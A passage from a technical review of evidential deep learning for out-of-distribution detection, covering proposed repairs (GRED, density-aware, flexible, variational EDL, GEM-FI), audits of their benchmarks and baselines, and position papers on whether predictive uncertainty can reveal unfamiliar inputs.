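The definition of OOD also becomes less clear when the classes are letters. In CIFAR-10, one output always means "truck", but in a multiple-choice test, the letter A can mean "gravity" in one question and "a magnet" in another. A question on a new subject adds no new class, since its correct answer is still one of the letters. Moving from OBQA to ARC is therefore closer to a covariate shift than a semantic one under the definitions used for images, and a good model should answer ARC questions rather than flag them. Reading evidence as a count of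 observations also makes little sense, because earlier questions with the answer A give no information about whether A is correct for a new question.

A language model has also read far more than the questions used for fine-tuning. McNamara suggests that ARC may effectively be in-distribution for a model trained on OBQA, or at most near-OOD, and that mathematics is a better example of far-OOD. A change in the number of options could count as a third category, "task OOD". *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly treats ARC as a small shift from OBQA, and undergraduate chemistry and physics as a larger one. If so, ARC may contain few unfamiliar questions, and the corrected AUROCs on ARC don't prove that evidential models miss such questions, though they do remove the published evidence that the models detect such a small shift.

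### Responses and related audits

Li and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. *When to Say “I’m Not Sure”* (2025), an article from their institute, the Munich Center for Machine Learning, repeated the claim that IB-EDL was better at spotting unfamiliar questions, but it came out before McNamara's study. Researchers still use IB-EDL for calibration. For example, *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos* (2026) combines methods in pairs of models and includes IB-EDL among them, a use that the OOD error does not undermine.

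McNamara raises a related concern about work by Nemani and colleagues (2025), who trained a language model on two-class Amazon reviews and tested it on ten-class Yahoo questions. They used entropy and mutual information instead of vacuity, but these scores also depend on the number of classes. The maximum entropy is 0.69 nats for two classes and 2.30 for ten. This difference would distort the out-of-distribution test only if the model's number of outputs changed with the dataset.

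Audits of other evaluations have found equally simple faults. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that in its version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the correct option came first in all 817 questions, so always answering A would have earned a perfect score. After the researchers shuffled the options, the same strategy scored 24.8%. In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski found that small variations in a network's architecture could change which OOD detector performed best on images.

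A simple control would expose an error like the one in the IB-EDL code. Researchers can randomly split the familiar test questions into two halves and run one half through the code for OOD data. Both halves come from the same distribution, so the AUROC should be about 0.5. A much higher value means the code processes the halves differently.

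## Proposed repairs and the results reported for them

Researchers have proposed many repairs to evidential networks, and their papers nearly always report a higher AUROC than standard EDL. Bootstrap distillation takes its uncertainty from many networks, while the repairs below, like IB-EDL for language models, keep a single network and change how it trains, where its evidence comes from, the shape of its distribution or its loss.

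### Zero-evidence regions

An evidential network can fail to learn from a training example. The gradient at each logit is the slope of the loss with respect to the evidence, multiplied by the slope of the activation function that turns the logit into evidence. ReLU has a slope of zero for every negative logit. If all K logits are negative, the example has no evidence for any class and no gradient, so its label has no effect on the weights. Only updates from other examples can move it out of this zero-evidence region. Pandey and Yu described the problem in a 2023 conference paper, which they and a colleague extended in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*.

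In a demonstration with a training set of four MNIST digits, an ordinary classifier soon learned all four, but an evidential network with ReLU learned only two. Its evidence for the other two fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of the 100 iterations.

Softplus and the exponential function always have some slope, but it shrinks along with the evidence. The paper proves that the exponential gives larger updates than softplus, but its slope is larger only by a factor of 1 + exp(o) at logit o. At a logit of −5, both slopes are about 0.007 and the factor is 1.007, so the exponential has almost no advantage at low evidence, where it is most needed. The usual penalty on evidence for wrong classes worsens the problem, because it pushes examples towards this low-evidence region and cannot pull them out.

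The repair, called GRED, adds the term

−(K/S) · o_y

to the loss whenever the correct class's logit o_y is negative. The vacuity K/S serves as a weight. The added gradient is −1 when there is no evidence, as in an ordinary classifier that is badly wrong, and −0.5 when S has doubled.

On full datasets, the activation function mattered much more than the new term. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 55.5% with ReLU, 75.6% with softplus, and 76.1% with softplus and the new term. The term helped much more when data were scarce. With five labelled images per CIFAR-100 class, it raised the accuracy of a pretrained vision transformer with exponential evidence from 49% to 77%.

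The paper's only OOD test used these few-shot networks, with SVHN as the unfamiliar data. In the five-shot case, GRED raised the AUROC from 0.633 to 0.882. The score was 1 minus the highest class probability, a first-order measure. It partly reflects total evidence, since a network with no evidence gives every class a probability of 1/K, but it is also high for ambiguous images, so the test does not show that vacuity improved. A classifier that gets 77% of familiar images right instead of 49% will usually be more confident on them, which could account for much of the gain in AUROC. The only baseline was the same network without the repair, and the only unfamiliar dataset, SVHN, is far-OOD for CIFAR-100.

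GRED fixes a training fault but does not resolve the theoretical objections. The new term depends only on the network's output and one label, so the ideal output still does not depend on the amount of data, and the term applies only to training examples. ReLU does not explain standard EDL's poor results in the probly benchmark, because Hofman and colleagues used the exponential function. A strong penalty can still lower accuracy with that function. With a penalty weight of 1 on CIFAR-100, standard EDL's accuracy fell to 34%, while GRED's stayed at about 70%.

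### Density at prediction time

On toy half-moon data like those of Ulmer and Cinà, standard EDL was uncertain along the boundary between the classes and confident almost everywhere else, including at unfamiliar points. Yoon and Kim (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, attribute this to missing information about distance from the training data. Their method keeps the loss of standard EDL but sets α_k = exp(z_k), where z_k is the logit, without adding 1. After training, they fit a normal distribution to the features of each class. A new input's log density becomes a score s, scaled so that the least typical training image has 0 and the most typical has 1, with values outside this range cut off. The prediction then uses

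α_k = exp(s · z_k).

For an input with logits (6, 0, −2), the score has the following effect.

| s | Parameters α | S | Highest probability | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (403.4, 1, 0.14) | 404.6 | 0.997 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | (20.1, 1, 0.37) | 21.5 | 0.936 | 0.14 |
| 0 | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 0.333 | 1 |

This addresses one of the objections, because the ranking of unfamiliar inputs no longer depends only on their logits, which can be arbitrary. Yoon and Kim prove that the prediction becomes uniform as an input moves infinitely far from the training data, whereas an ordinary ReLU network becomes certain.

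The repair has weak points, however. If all three logits were −2, lowering s from 1 to 0 would raise S from 0.41 to 3, so low density would add evidence. The training penalty makes such logits unlikely on familiar inputs but does not rule them out on unfamiliar ones. The scale also depends on the least typical training image, so one strange image could leave many unfamiliar inputs with a score well above 0. Feature collapse also remains possible, because spectral normalization limits how far each layer can stretch differences between inputs but not how far it can shrink them. Unlike the density-based evidence of Carlotti and colleagues, s does not grow with the number of training examples, so S is still not a count of observations.

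Much of the gain reported for density-aware EDL may come from spectral normalization alone. *GEM-FI* (Mohammed, Daneshfar and Liò, 2026) added spectral normalization to standard EDL without a density model. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, accuracy rose from 83.6% to 91.0%, and AUPR on SVHN rose from 0.791 to 0.852. The paper reports 91.1% and 0.855 for density-aware EDL. The density score seems to matter more on CIFAR-100, where AUPR is 0.842 for standard EDL, 0.865 with spectral normalization added, and 0.882 for density-aware EDL.

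### Distributions with several peaks

A Dirichlet distribution whose parameters all exceed 1 has a single peak. If a smudged digit may be a 4 or a 9, such a distribution can represent an even chance of either, but not the belief that the image is clearly one of them and the network cannot tell which. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2025) replaces the single Dirichlet with a mixture of K Dirichlets, one for each class. The k-th has parameters α with τ added to α_k, and its weight in the mixture is w_k. The network outputs α, τ and the weights. Standard EDL is the special case with τ = 1 and w_k = α_k/S, where S is the sum of the parameters in α.

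Their epistemic score is the sum of the variances of the class probabilities. With three classes, the following distributions show how it behaves.

| Distribution | Mean prediction | Epistemic score |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet (11, 11, 1) | 0.48, 0.48, 0.04 | 0.023 |
| Equal mixture of (21, 1, 1) and (1, 21, 1) | 0.48, 0.48, 0.04 | 0.385 |
| Flat Dirichlet (1, 1, 1) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.167 |

The mixture has the same mean as the first Dirichlet, but its score is 17 times higher. It also scores higher than the flat distribution, which represents complete ignorance. A network that used two peaks for ambiguous digits would therefore rank them as less familiar than an input for which it had no evidence. The extra flexibility allows a network to separate ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones but does not guarantee that it will.

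In one experiment, Yoon and Kim trained networks on clean and ambiguous MNIST digits and tested them on pictures of clothing. Standard EDL's scores for ambiguous digits and clothing overlapped heavily, while the flexible version's scores rose from clean digits to ambiguous digits to clothing, as intended.

The new loss, however, brings back the oldest theoretical problem, because it again favours a point mass whatever the sample size. The loss is the expected squared error plus the squared error of the weights w_k, with no penalty for departing from a flat distribution, so raising α in fixed proportions lowers it by shrinking the variance. Only spectral normalization and a finite training time limit the evidence. Yoon and Kim report that epistemic uncertainty falls with more data, but the loss cannot be the reason.

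Mohammed and colleagues combined three evidential output layers on shared features, with a small network that sets their weights for each input. The model also has a density score and a learned energy, which is meant to be higher for inputs unlike the training data. It did no better than standard EDL by AUROC. When trained on CIFAR-10 and scored by total evidence, its AUROC was 0.813 on SVHN and 0.746 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.815 and 0.809 for standard EDL.

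The full model, GEM-FI, reached 0.951 and 0.891. It adds a preference for output layers with stable predictions and two loss terms. One term trains the energy, partly on synthetic outliers, and the other rewards confident predictions on familiar inputs and uncertain ones on outliers. On SVHN, adding the preference for stable layers lowered the mixture's AUPR from 0.906 to 0.750, and adding the energy term then raised it to 0.949. Removing the synthetic outliers from the full model lowered its AUPR only from 0.926 to 0.918.

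The energy gate multiplies the class probabilities, which the model then rescales to sum to 1, so an equally low gate for every class changes nothing. Total evidence stays the same whatever the gate's values, so the gate does not suppress evidence quite as the paper describes. The energy term must help in other ways, such as changing the features that the network learns or the weights given to the output layers. Most of the benefit is also available without a second-order score. GEM-FI's highest class probability gave AUROCs of 0.937 and 0.881, close to the results for total evidence.

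### Changes to the loss

*Uncertainty Estimation by Fisher Information-based Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) argues that standard EDL hinders learning evidence for examples with high data uncertainty. Its method reweights the loss with Fisher information, a measure of how sharply observations constrain a parameter. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* presents Relaxed EDL, which simplifies the loss and treats the 1 in α = e + 1 as a setting to tune.

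*Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* keeps the 1 that standard EDL adds to each class's evidence and derives a new loss from variational inference, which approximates a Bayesian posterior with the closest member of a simpler family. The new loss is the squared-error loss of standard EDL plus β times the KL divergence from a flat Dirichlet, with the KL term now applied to the evidence for every class, including the correct one. Shen and colleagues had already analysed this version of EDL.

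The derivation applies Bayesian inference to each image separately. It treats the image's class probabilities as unknown and its label as a single observation, so the size of the training set has no effect. β determines the ideal amount of evidence. For an image that certainly belongs to one of ten classes, the loss is lowest at about 5 units of evidence if β is 0.1 and at about 0.35 units if β is 0.5. The vacuity is then 0.66 or 0.97, even though the image is unambiguous. The paper gives β as 0.5 for CIFAR-10 in one place but lists only candidates up to 0.1 in another.

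The paper also proves that adding exactly 1 minimises an upper bound on the error for new data, because the bound grows with the added amount and the proof requires that amount to be at least 1. Density-aware EDL adds nothing and relaxed EDL tunes the amount, so the proof does not establish whether adding 1 is best for either method.

A second change deals with distant inputs more directly. The final layer computes the evidence from the angle between an image's features and a learned prototype r_k for each class:

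e_k = softplus(γ(cos(features, r_k) − m)).

With γ = 10 and m = 0.5, a cosine of 0.9 gives 4.0 units of evidence and a cosine of 0.2 gives 0.05, regardless of the feature vector's length. Evidence therefore cannot grow without limit along a ray, as it can in standard EDL. However, it does not necessarily fall for distant inputs, because their feature vectors may still point towards a prototype.

The two changes improved on standard EDL only when combined. Standard EDL had an average AUROC of 0.817 across SVHN, photographs of flowers and CIFAR-100. The new loss without the cosine layer had 0.781, the cosine layer without the KL term had 0.795, and the two together reached 0.897. Because the new loss did not help without the cosine layer, these results give little support to the loss's derivation.

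### Baselines and near-OOD results

The two 2026 papers tested several of these repairs on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, and the table gives the resulting AUROCs. The columns headed GEM-FI come from Mohammed and colleagues and use their epistemic scores.

| Method | GEM-FI tests, SVHN | GEM-FI tests, CIFAR-100 | Variational tests, SVHN | Variational tests, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
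| Standard EDL | 0.815 | 0.809 | 0.804 | 0.826 |
| Fisher-information EDL | 0.864 | 0.819 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Density-aware EDL | 0.893 | 0.861 | – | – |
| Relaxed EDL | 0.922 | 0.867 | 0.909 | 0.874 |
| Flexible EDL | – | – | 0.822 | 0.873 |
| GEM-FI | 0.951 | 0.891 | – | – |
| Variational EDL | – | – | 0.936 | 0.876 |
| Plain classifier | – | – | 0.838 | 0.727 |
| Ensemble of five | – | – | 0.873 | 0.843 |

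The baseline figures in the GEM-FI columns are doubtful. In the CIFAR-10 tests, every baseline except relaxed EDL has identical standard deviations for AUROC and AUPR. For dropout, PostNet and the Prior Networks, each AUROC is also about half a percentage point below the AUPR. Separate measurements would hardly ever produce this pattern. GEM-FI also has the highest AUPR, at 0.926 on SVHN and 0.902 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.899 and 0.883 for relaxed EDL.

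Poor training of the baselines is a more general problem. Standard EDL classified only 82% to 84% of CIFAR-10 images correctly in these two papers, whereas *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* reports 95% for an unrepaired evidential ResNet-18 with softplus. The plain classifier in the variational tests reached 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and an AUROC of 0.727 on CIFAR-100. On the same pair of datasets, the plain classifier of Hofman and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.872, and their ensemble of ten had 0.901. Training differed between the studies, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but GEM-FI (0.891) and variational EDL (0.876) score about the same as a well-trained plain classifier and below a well-trained ensemble.

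Only the variational paper included an ensemble, and neither paper gives results for a strong detector based on feature distances. Mohammed and colleagues list ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance, two established detectors, among their baselines, but their results tables contain neither.

Aguilar, Raducanu and Radeva (2025), in *Multi-label out-of-distribution detection via evidential learning*, studied photographs with several labels. They gave each label its own distribution, with separate evidence for and against the label's presence. Vacuity works badly here because it is also low when there is strong evidence against every label. They therefore scored images by the evidence for the labels, the evidence against them, or both, and reported that their approach outperformed several leading methods. All the OOD images came from one subset of ImageNet-22K.

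Both 2026 papers tested near-OOD detection with CIFAR-100, and the gains there were smaller than on SVHN. Variational EDL's AUROC was less than 0.002 higher than relaxed EDL's, and its FPR@95 was worse, at 65.6% compared with 57.7% for relaxed EDL and 60.0% for the ensemble. Its clearest success was on medical images. With blood cells as the in-distribution data and other tissues and organs as the OOD data, its average AUROC was 0.752, compared with 0.517 for the ensemble and 0.299 for standard EDL. These images are far-OOD to a human eye, but most of the other methods scored near or below chance.

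Mohammed and colleagues may also have used OOD data to choose some of their settings. They varied the number of output layers and the weights of two loss terms, and measured AUPR on SVHN for each value. The values used for their main results gave the highest AUPR in all three comparisons, and the researchers do not say whether they had fixed those values beforehand. Most neighbouring values lowered AUPR by less than one percentage point, so tuning on SVHN could explain a narrow lead over relaxed EDL but not the much larger one over standard EDL.

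## Position arguments against uncertainty as a detector, and the replies

The repairs all assume that a classifier's uncertainty would reveal unfamiliar inputs if it were measured well enough. Several position papers from 2025 and 2026 examine that assumption. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) reject it most sweepingly in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, an extended version of their ICML 2025 position paper. They call the use of supervised models for OOD detection "a wholly misspecified enterprise, with no easy fix". (This is a different group from the developers of IB-EDL.)

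### Label uncertainty and unfamiliarity

Training on photographs of cats and dogs rewards a network for learning whatever separates the two. Its uncertainty therefore concerns which label applies, whereas detection requires determining whether the input came from a different distribution. Li and colleagues give the example of showing this classifier an airplane. The airplane looks nothing like either animal, but it may share a feature that the network uses to tell them apart, and the network may then label it a dog with high confidence. If the network recognises dogs by their long snouts, for instance, the airplane's nose might be enough to produce that label.

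They derive two kinds of error from these premises. A detector can flag a photograph from the training distribution because the photograph is hard to label. It can also accept an unfamiliar photograph that resembles a clear case of a known class. Training on more photographs of cats and dogs would not necessarily help, because a model doesn't need to learn about wings to classify them.

Feature-distance detectors have a related problem. They flag an input if its features lie far from those of the training data, but the network may never have learned the features that set the new input apart. Even if it has, those features may occupy only a few of hundreds of dimensions, and the user cannot tell which dimensions matter without examples of the OOD data.

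The argument shows that supervised training does not guarantee detection. Detection may still succeed on a particular input, since the airplane may happen to produce weak and conflicting signals. How often the errors occur has to be measured by experiment.

### Evidence from ordinary classifiers

Li and colleagues tested small versions of their example. They trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. In another test, a small network trained on automobiles and trucks classified many dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks. Training on only two or three classes does little to encourage varied features, so these results show that the failure is possible but not how common it is.

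A test on larger networks used ImageNet photographs that show objects from several of its categories. A picture of a desk may contain a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, and a classifier that must choose one label will reasonably be uncertain. The test used human annotations to find such images and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from categories outside the usual thousand. Uncertainty separated the two sets with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The comparison deliberately uses the most difficult familiar images, so how much this affects a detector in practice depends on how many of its inputs are ambiguous.

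Detectors also often made the opposite error of accepting OOD images. FPR@95 is the share of OOD images that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ImageNet images. Across 14 pretrained models and three OOD sets, it averaged 66.5% when the score was the highest class probability, and above 60% for the other scores tested. Random guessing would give 95%, so these detectors do much better than chance but still miss most OOD images.

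Results vary widely around the average. On ImageNet-OOD, a ResNet-50 accepted 77% of the unfamiliar images. The largest model, a vision transformer pretrained on 142 million images, accepted 56%, or 45% with the largest logit as its score. On Textures, the same transformer accepted 34% with the largest logit. Scale and a better score reduce the errors considerably, but Li and colleagues are right that neither eliminates them.

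They also tried to measure how much error no detector could avoid. For each model, they trained a linear classifier on the model's features to separate familiar from unfamiliar images, using labelled examples of both. They counted whatever this "oracle" could not separate as irreducible error. For the largest transformer, this error was still over 5 percentage points of AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. But the oracle is linear, and a curved boundary might separate the same features better. The error also depends on the network's features, so another network could have less.

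The gap between the oracle and real detectors may be the more useful finding. When Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that best separated a given OOD set from in-distribution data, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Much of the missing information was therefore already in the features, but a user would need to know what kind of OOD input to expect to extract it.

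The language test is less convincing. A BART model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted about 95% of examples from SNLI, which is no better than guessing. But SNLI poses the same task with sentences taken from image captions. A model that still answers correctly need not flag them, and Li and colleagues recommend that models handle such shifts rather than flag them. On QNLI, adapted from questions about Wikipedia, the model accepted between 83% and 88%.

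Benchmark errors can also be mistaken for detector failures. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a near-OOD benchmark whose OOD set included one of the classifier's training classes. Correcting the error raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents this finding as complementary to the argument about supervised classifiers, which concerns clean benchmarks.

### Application to Dirichlet networks

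Li and colleagues tested ordinary classifiers, feature distances, one Bayesian approximation and several generative models, but no Dirichlet network, so any conclusion about evidential methods has to come from their argument alone.

Part of the argument does not apply directly to Dirichlet networks. Unlike a softmax, they can assign no evidence to either "cat" or "dog", or plenty to both, so in principle vacuity avoids the confusion found in the multi-label test.

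In practice, standard EDL loses much of that advantage because its loss favours high vacuity for ambiguous familiar inputs. It can also fail to detect the airplane. If the airplane's nose produces 20 units of evidence for "dog" and none for "cat", the vacuity is 2/22, or 0.09, just as it would be for a clear photograph of a dog. The network can express "neither" through high vacuity, but training on cats and dogs doesn't teach it to do so for an airplane. PostNet and NatPN compute evidence from features, so the objection about missing features applies to them too.

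Prior Networks at least have a training signal for unfamiliar inputs. The closest test of this approach used outlier exposure, which adds OOD images to the training of an ordinary classifier and rewards it for giving all classes equal probability on them. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without a set of outliers drawn from Tiny ImageNet categories. Outlier exposure improved the detection of most new classes, though not of MNIST digits. It also cut accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10%, both on images of the same classes from other collections and on artificially corrupted images. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell as well.

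A network trained to be uncertain about many unusual images may also become uncertain about unusual images of a known class. Prior Networks could have the same problem, but their target is a flat Dirichlet instead of equal class probabilities, and this experiment used one architecture and one source of outliers.

Adding an explicit "other" class had a similar weakness, because it worked only where the test images resembled the examples chosen for that class. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It placed bottles and cans in the "other" class, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

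### The infinite-data argument

Many researchers would reply that epistemic uncertainty, rather than total uncertainty, is the right signal. Li and colleagues answer with a thought experiment. As the amount of in-distribution training data grows without limit, the posterior distribution over the network's weights contracts, and epistemic uncertainty vanishes for every input. Out-of-distribution inputs, such as airplanes, would still exist, so low epistemic uncertainty cannot mean that an input is in-distribution.

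An experiment with a Bayesian last layer illustrates this. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet supplies fixed features, and a linear layer learns to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. A Laplace approximation models uncertainty about that layer's weights as a normal distribution around the best single solution. With more training data, this distribution contracted and OOD detection worsened, approaching the performance of the same classifier without weight uncertainty.

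The argument is weakest where it infers certainty everywhere from contraction, because training data can only rule out models that make wrong predictions on the training distribution. Networks that match the best predictor wherever there are data can still give different outputs elsewhere. *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (De Mathelin, Deheeger et al., 2023) treats this disagreement as a separate source of uncertainty, which can stay large even with infinitely many observations.

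Suppose a two-class model has the logit w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is zero in every training example. The data determine that w₁ is 2 but carry no information about w₂, which is equally likely to be 1 or −1 under the prior.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Probability if w₂ = 1 | Probability if w₂ = −1 | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), familiar | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| (1, 3), unfamiliar | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

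The 0.35 nats remain whether there are a thousand examples or a billion. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) had already found that enough training data could eliminate epistemic uncertainty, except on out-of-distribution data. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) makes the same exception and offers it as a principled basis for out-of-distribution detection.

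The last-layer experiment allows little such disagreement. A linear layer on fixed features has a limited number of weights, and varied training images are likely to determine nearly all of them. The features, about which a full Bayesian network would also be uncertain, cannot change. The experiment shows what happens when the data identify the model, as in the two-function example of D'Angelo and Henning, but it does not show that the data must also identify a large network.

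Lower uncertainty need not harm detection, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. In a regression with one unknown slope, the epistemic variance at x is proportional to x²/n for n training examples. An input ten times further from zero always has 100 times the variance, so the ranking is the same after a million examples as after a hundred. The ranking is lost only if the uncertainty becomes exactly zero, or if the score also includes aleatoric uncertainty, which does not shrink with more data and eventually far exceeds the epistemic part. The Laplace experiment used the highest class probability as its score, which mixes both kinds of uncertainty.

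These objections refute the claim that epistemic uncertainty must stop working as data accumulate. The two-function example still supports the weaker claim that perfect knowledge of epistemic uncertainty does not guarantee detection. The infinite-data argument does not apply to evidential networks, whose ideal vacuity depends on the penalty weight and not on the amount of data, but only because vacuity is not epistemic uncertainty.

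### Disagreement that ensembles do not find

Networks that could disagree about an input may not do so after training, and De Mathelin and colleagues blame common training practices. Weight decay and small initial weights steer every network towards solutions with small weights, although solutions with large weights may fit the data equally well. Researchers also tend to choose settings by performance on in-distribution validation data, where diverse and uniform ensembles score about the same. On the two half-moons dataset, all members of an ensemble separated the classes with nearly straight boundaries, so they agreed in large regions without data.

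Their remedy learns a distribution over the weights by minimising the average training loss minus λ times the distribution's entropy. The entropy term spreads the distribution as widely as the training loss permits. The method ranked among the best three in every configuration of their benchmark, which included more than thirty competitors. It assumes that some network of the chosen architecture is close to the truth, and they warn that it may miss epistemic uncertainty if this assumption is false.

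*Stable but Hidden* (2026) formally states the general limit that disagreement within any finite set of models that fit the data cannot exceed the disagreement among all such models. It can be far smaller if the set leaves out some direction that the data do not constrain. Agreement between ten networks is therefore weak evidence that the data determine the answer.

In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann argue that the presence of shortcuts determines whether epistemic uncertainty appears as disagreement between models. Shortcuts are easy cues that predict the label in the training data but are not what the task is about. For example, a classifier might recognise cows by their shape or by the grass around them. Networks that rely on different cues would disagree about a cow on a beach, but networks that all rely on the grass would not.

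*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that epistemic uncertainty outside the training data can still be reduced if someone collects and labels examples there. That works for a dog in unusual light, but not for an airplane, because neither "cat" nor "dog" would be a correct label and no amount of labelling could show which of the networks was right. Their disagreement may still be a useful warning, but it is hard to describe as uncertainty about a correct answer.

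### Richer measures of ignorance

Other critics of evidential networks want to improve second-order methods rather than abandon them. Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, agree that many evidential losses fail to reduce epistemic uncertainty as data accumulate. They add that some methods depend on OOD training data, which may be unavailable or inadequate. They also criticize slow prediction, which is hard to reconcile with the single forward pass that attracted users to these methods.

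Manchingal and colleagues argue that the deeper fault is using a single probability distribution to express ignorance. The probability of drawing the ace of spades from a standard deck is 1 in 52, but an unknown deck may have missing cards, duplicates or jokers. A Bayesian must still distribute a total belief of 1 over the possibilities, and the result may look much the same for weak evidence as for none. They prefer credal sets, probability intervals and random sets. A random-set network can assign belief to a group of classes, such as "cat or dog", without dividing it between them.

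Their evidence includes a comparison on CIFAR-10 in which four models of this kind had higher and more consistent AUROCs than an ordinary classifier, two ensemble methods and two Bayesian ones. It contains no evidential network, so it doesn't test whether sets do better than Dirichlet distributions. The probly benchmark, which did include evidential networks, also placed several credal methods near the top.

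But Li and colleagues' objection applies to sets as well as distributions. A random set over two classes can express complete ignorance about whether an airplane is a cat or a dog. Nothing in the mathematics makes the network produce that output, however, because it has learned only from cats and dogs. A more expressive output lets the network represent ignorance, but what would make it do so remains an open question.

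### Incomplete estimates

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) locate the fault in the estimates. Their position paper, *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, covers ensembles and Bayesian networks as well as evidential ones. It divides epistemic uncertainty into five sources:

- approximation error, when no available model matches the truth;
- estimation bias, when limited data and regularisation pull the average trained model away from the best available one;
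- data uncertainty, from the particular training set;
- procedural uncertainty, from random choices such as the starting weights;
- distributional uncertainty, from a shift between training and test data.

Existing methods measure disagreement, so they miss any error that all the models share. Suppose that every member of an ensemble predicts 0.2 where the true function equals 1, and that the noise variance is 0.0016. The members agree, so the epistemic estimate is zero. Each member also estimates the noise variance, but it learns the average squared error, 0.64 + 0.0016, so the ensemble reports the shared error as noise, with a variance about 400 times the true value.

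Jiménez and colleagues trained a deep ensemble on a curve that oscillates rapidly at one end. In that region the noise was close to zero and the predictions were plainly wrong, yet the ensemble's aleatoric estimate was high and its epistemic estimate was low. This helps explain why a total-uncertainty score can detect inputs that a purely epistemic score misses.

They also measured how much of the remaining variation an ensemble captures by training 10 networks with different starting weights on each of 20 training sets drawn from the same source. An ordinary ensemble of 10 networks, all trained on one dataset, captured only the variation due to starting weights and underestimated the total. Ensembles trained on resampled data still underestimated it. These tests used regression with known or approximated data sources.

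Procedural uncertainty, as Jiménez and colleagues define it, is relevant to the infinite-data argument because it remains even with unlimited data. Training from different starting weights can still produce different networks. Li and colleagues treat a deep ensemble as an approximation to a Bayesian posterior, but for this reason its members may keep giving different predictions when an exact posterior would have contracted.

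Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would measure something other than whether an input is out of distribution. Jiménez and colleagues count distribution shift as a source of epistemic uncertainty, so by their definition a complete estimate would have to include it. They cite Li and colleagues' doubts about OOD detection, but use them to argue that detection is a poor test of uncertainty estimates, since a method can succeed at it for unrelated reasons. Their experiments do not measure distributional uncertainty, so they offer no evidence that anyone could estimate it from familiar data alone.

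Their practical advice is to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds, check for bias separately and combine several methods. For an ensemble, a high score is then a reason for concern, but a low score does not show that an input is safe. Estimates from evidential networks cannot be treated as lower bounds, because they can be too high as well as too low. Even the ideal estimate stays above zero when there is enough data to remove all reducible uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues therefore describe evidential estimates as "tightly controlled by regularization" and meaningful only relative to one another.

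### Models of the inputs

If uncertainty about labels cannot establish whether an input is familiar, a model of the inputs might. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) argue for this in *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, a position paper published at ICML 2026. They add domain uncertainty to the aleatoric and epistemic kinds and define it through p(x), the probability of the input itself under the training distribution. The full representation is then the joint distribution

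p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x).

One argument against relying on ensembles is that different degrees of shift may receive similar scores because disagreement is bounded. With M equally weighted members, disagreement can add at most ln M to the predictive entropy, or 1.61 nats for five members. The bound is correct, but it would matter for detection only if many inputs came close to it, since scores below the maximum can still rank inputs well.

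Their experiment used five networks trained on CIFAR-10 and a test set of 80% CIFAR-10 and 20% SVHN images. They discarded the most uncertain images and measured accuracy on the rest, counting SVHN images as errors. Epistemic uncertainty gave the worst results, while aleatoric uncertainty and the highest class probability did better. Discarding CIFAR-10 images that the networks misclassify also raises accuracy, so the experiment does not test detection alone. In the probly benchmark, an ensemble's mutual information separated the same two datasets well.

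An oracle that multiplied the class probability by the "true" input density did best by a wide margin. But nobody knows the true density of CIFAR-10 photographs, so the oracle presumably relied on knowing which images came from SVHN. Its lead shows the value of perfect detection but is little evidence of how well a fitted density model would do.

Aldomà and colleagues cite Li and colleagues in support, but Li and colleagues also reject density models in the extended version of their paper. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is OOD depend on the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x | ID), and a model of the familiar data gives only the denominator. In their one-dimensional example, familiar and OOD data follow normal distributions with variance 1 and means of 0 and 2, respectively. A density model that matches the familiar data exactly has an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model, with its mean moved far to the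 left, gives lower density to inputs further right and reaches 0.921, the highest AUROC possible in this example.

The example is less damaging than it looks because its result depends on where the OOD data lie. If their mean were −2 instead, the exact model would still score 0.855, but the wrong one would fall to 0.079. Deliberately distorting the density helps only someone who already knows where the OOD inputs will be. Without that knowledge, the exact density is a reasonable compromise, though not an optimal one.

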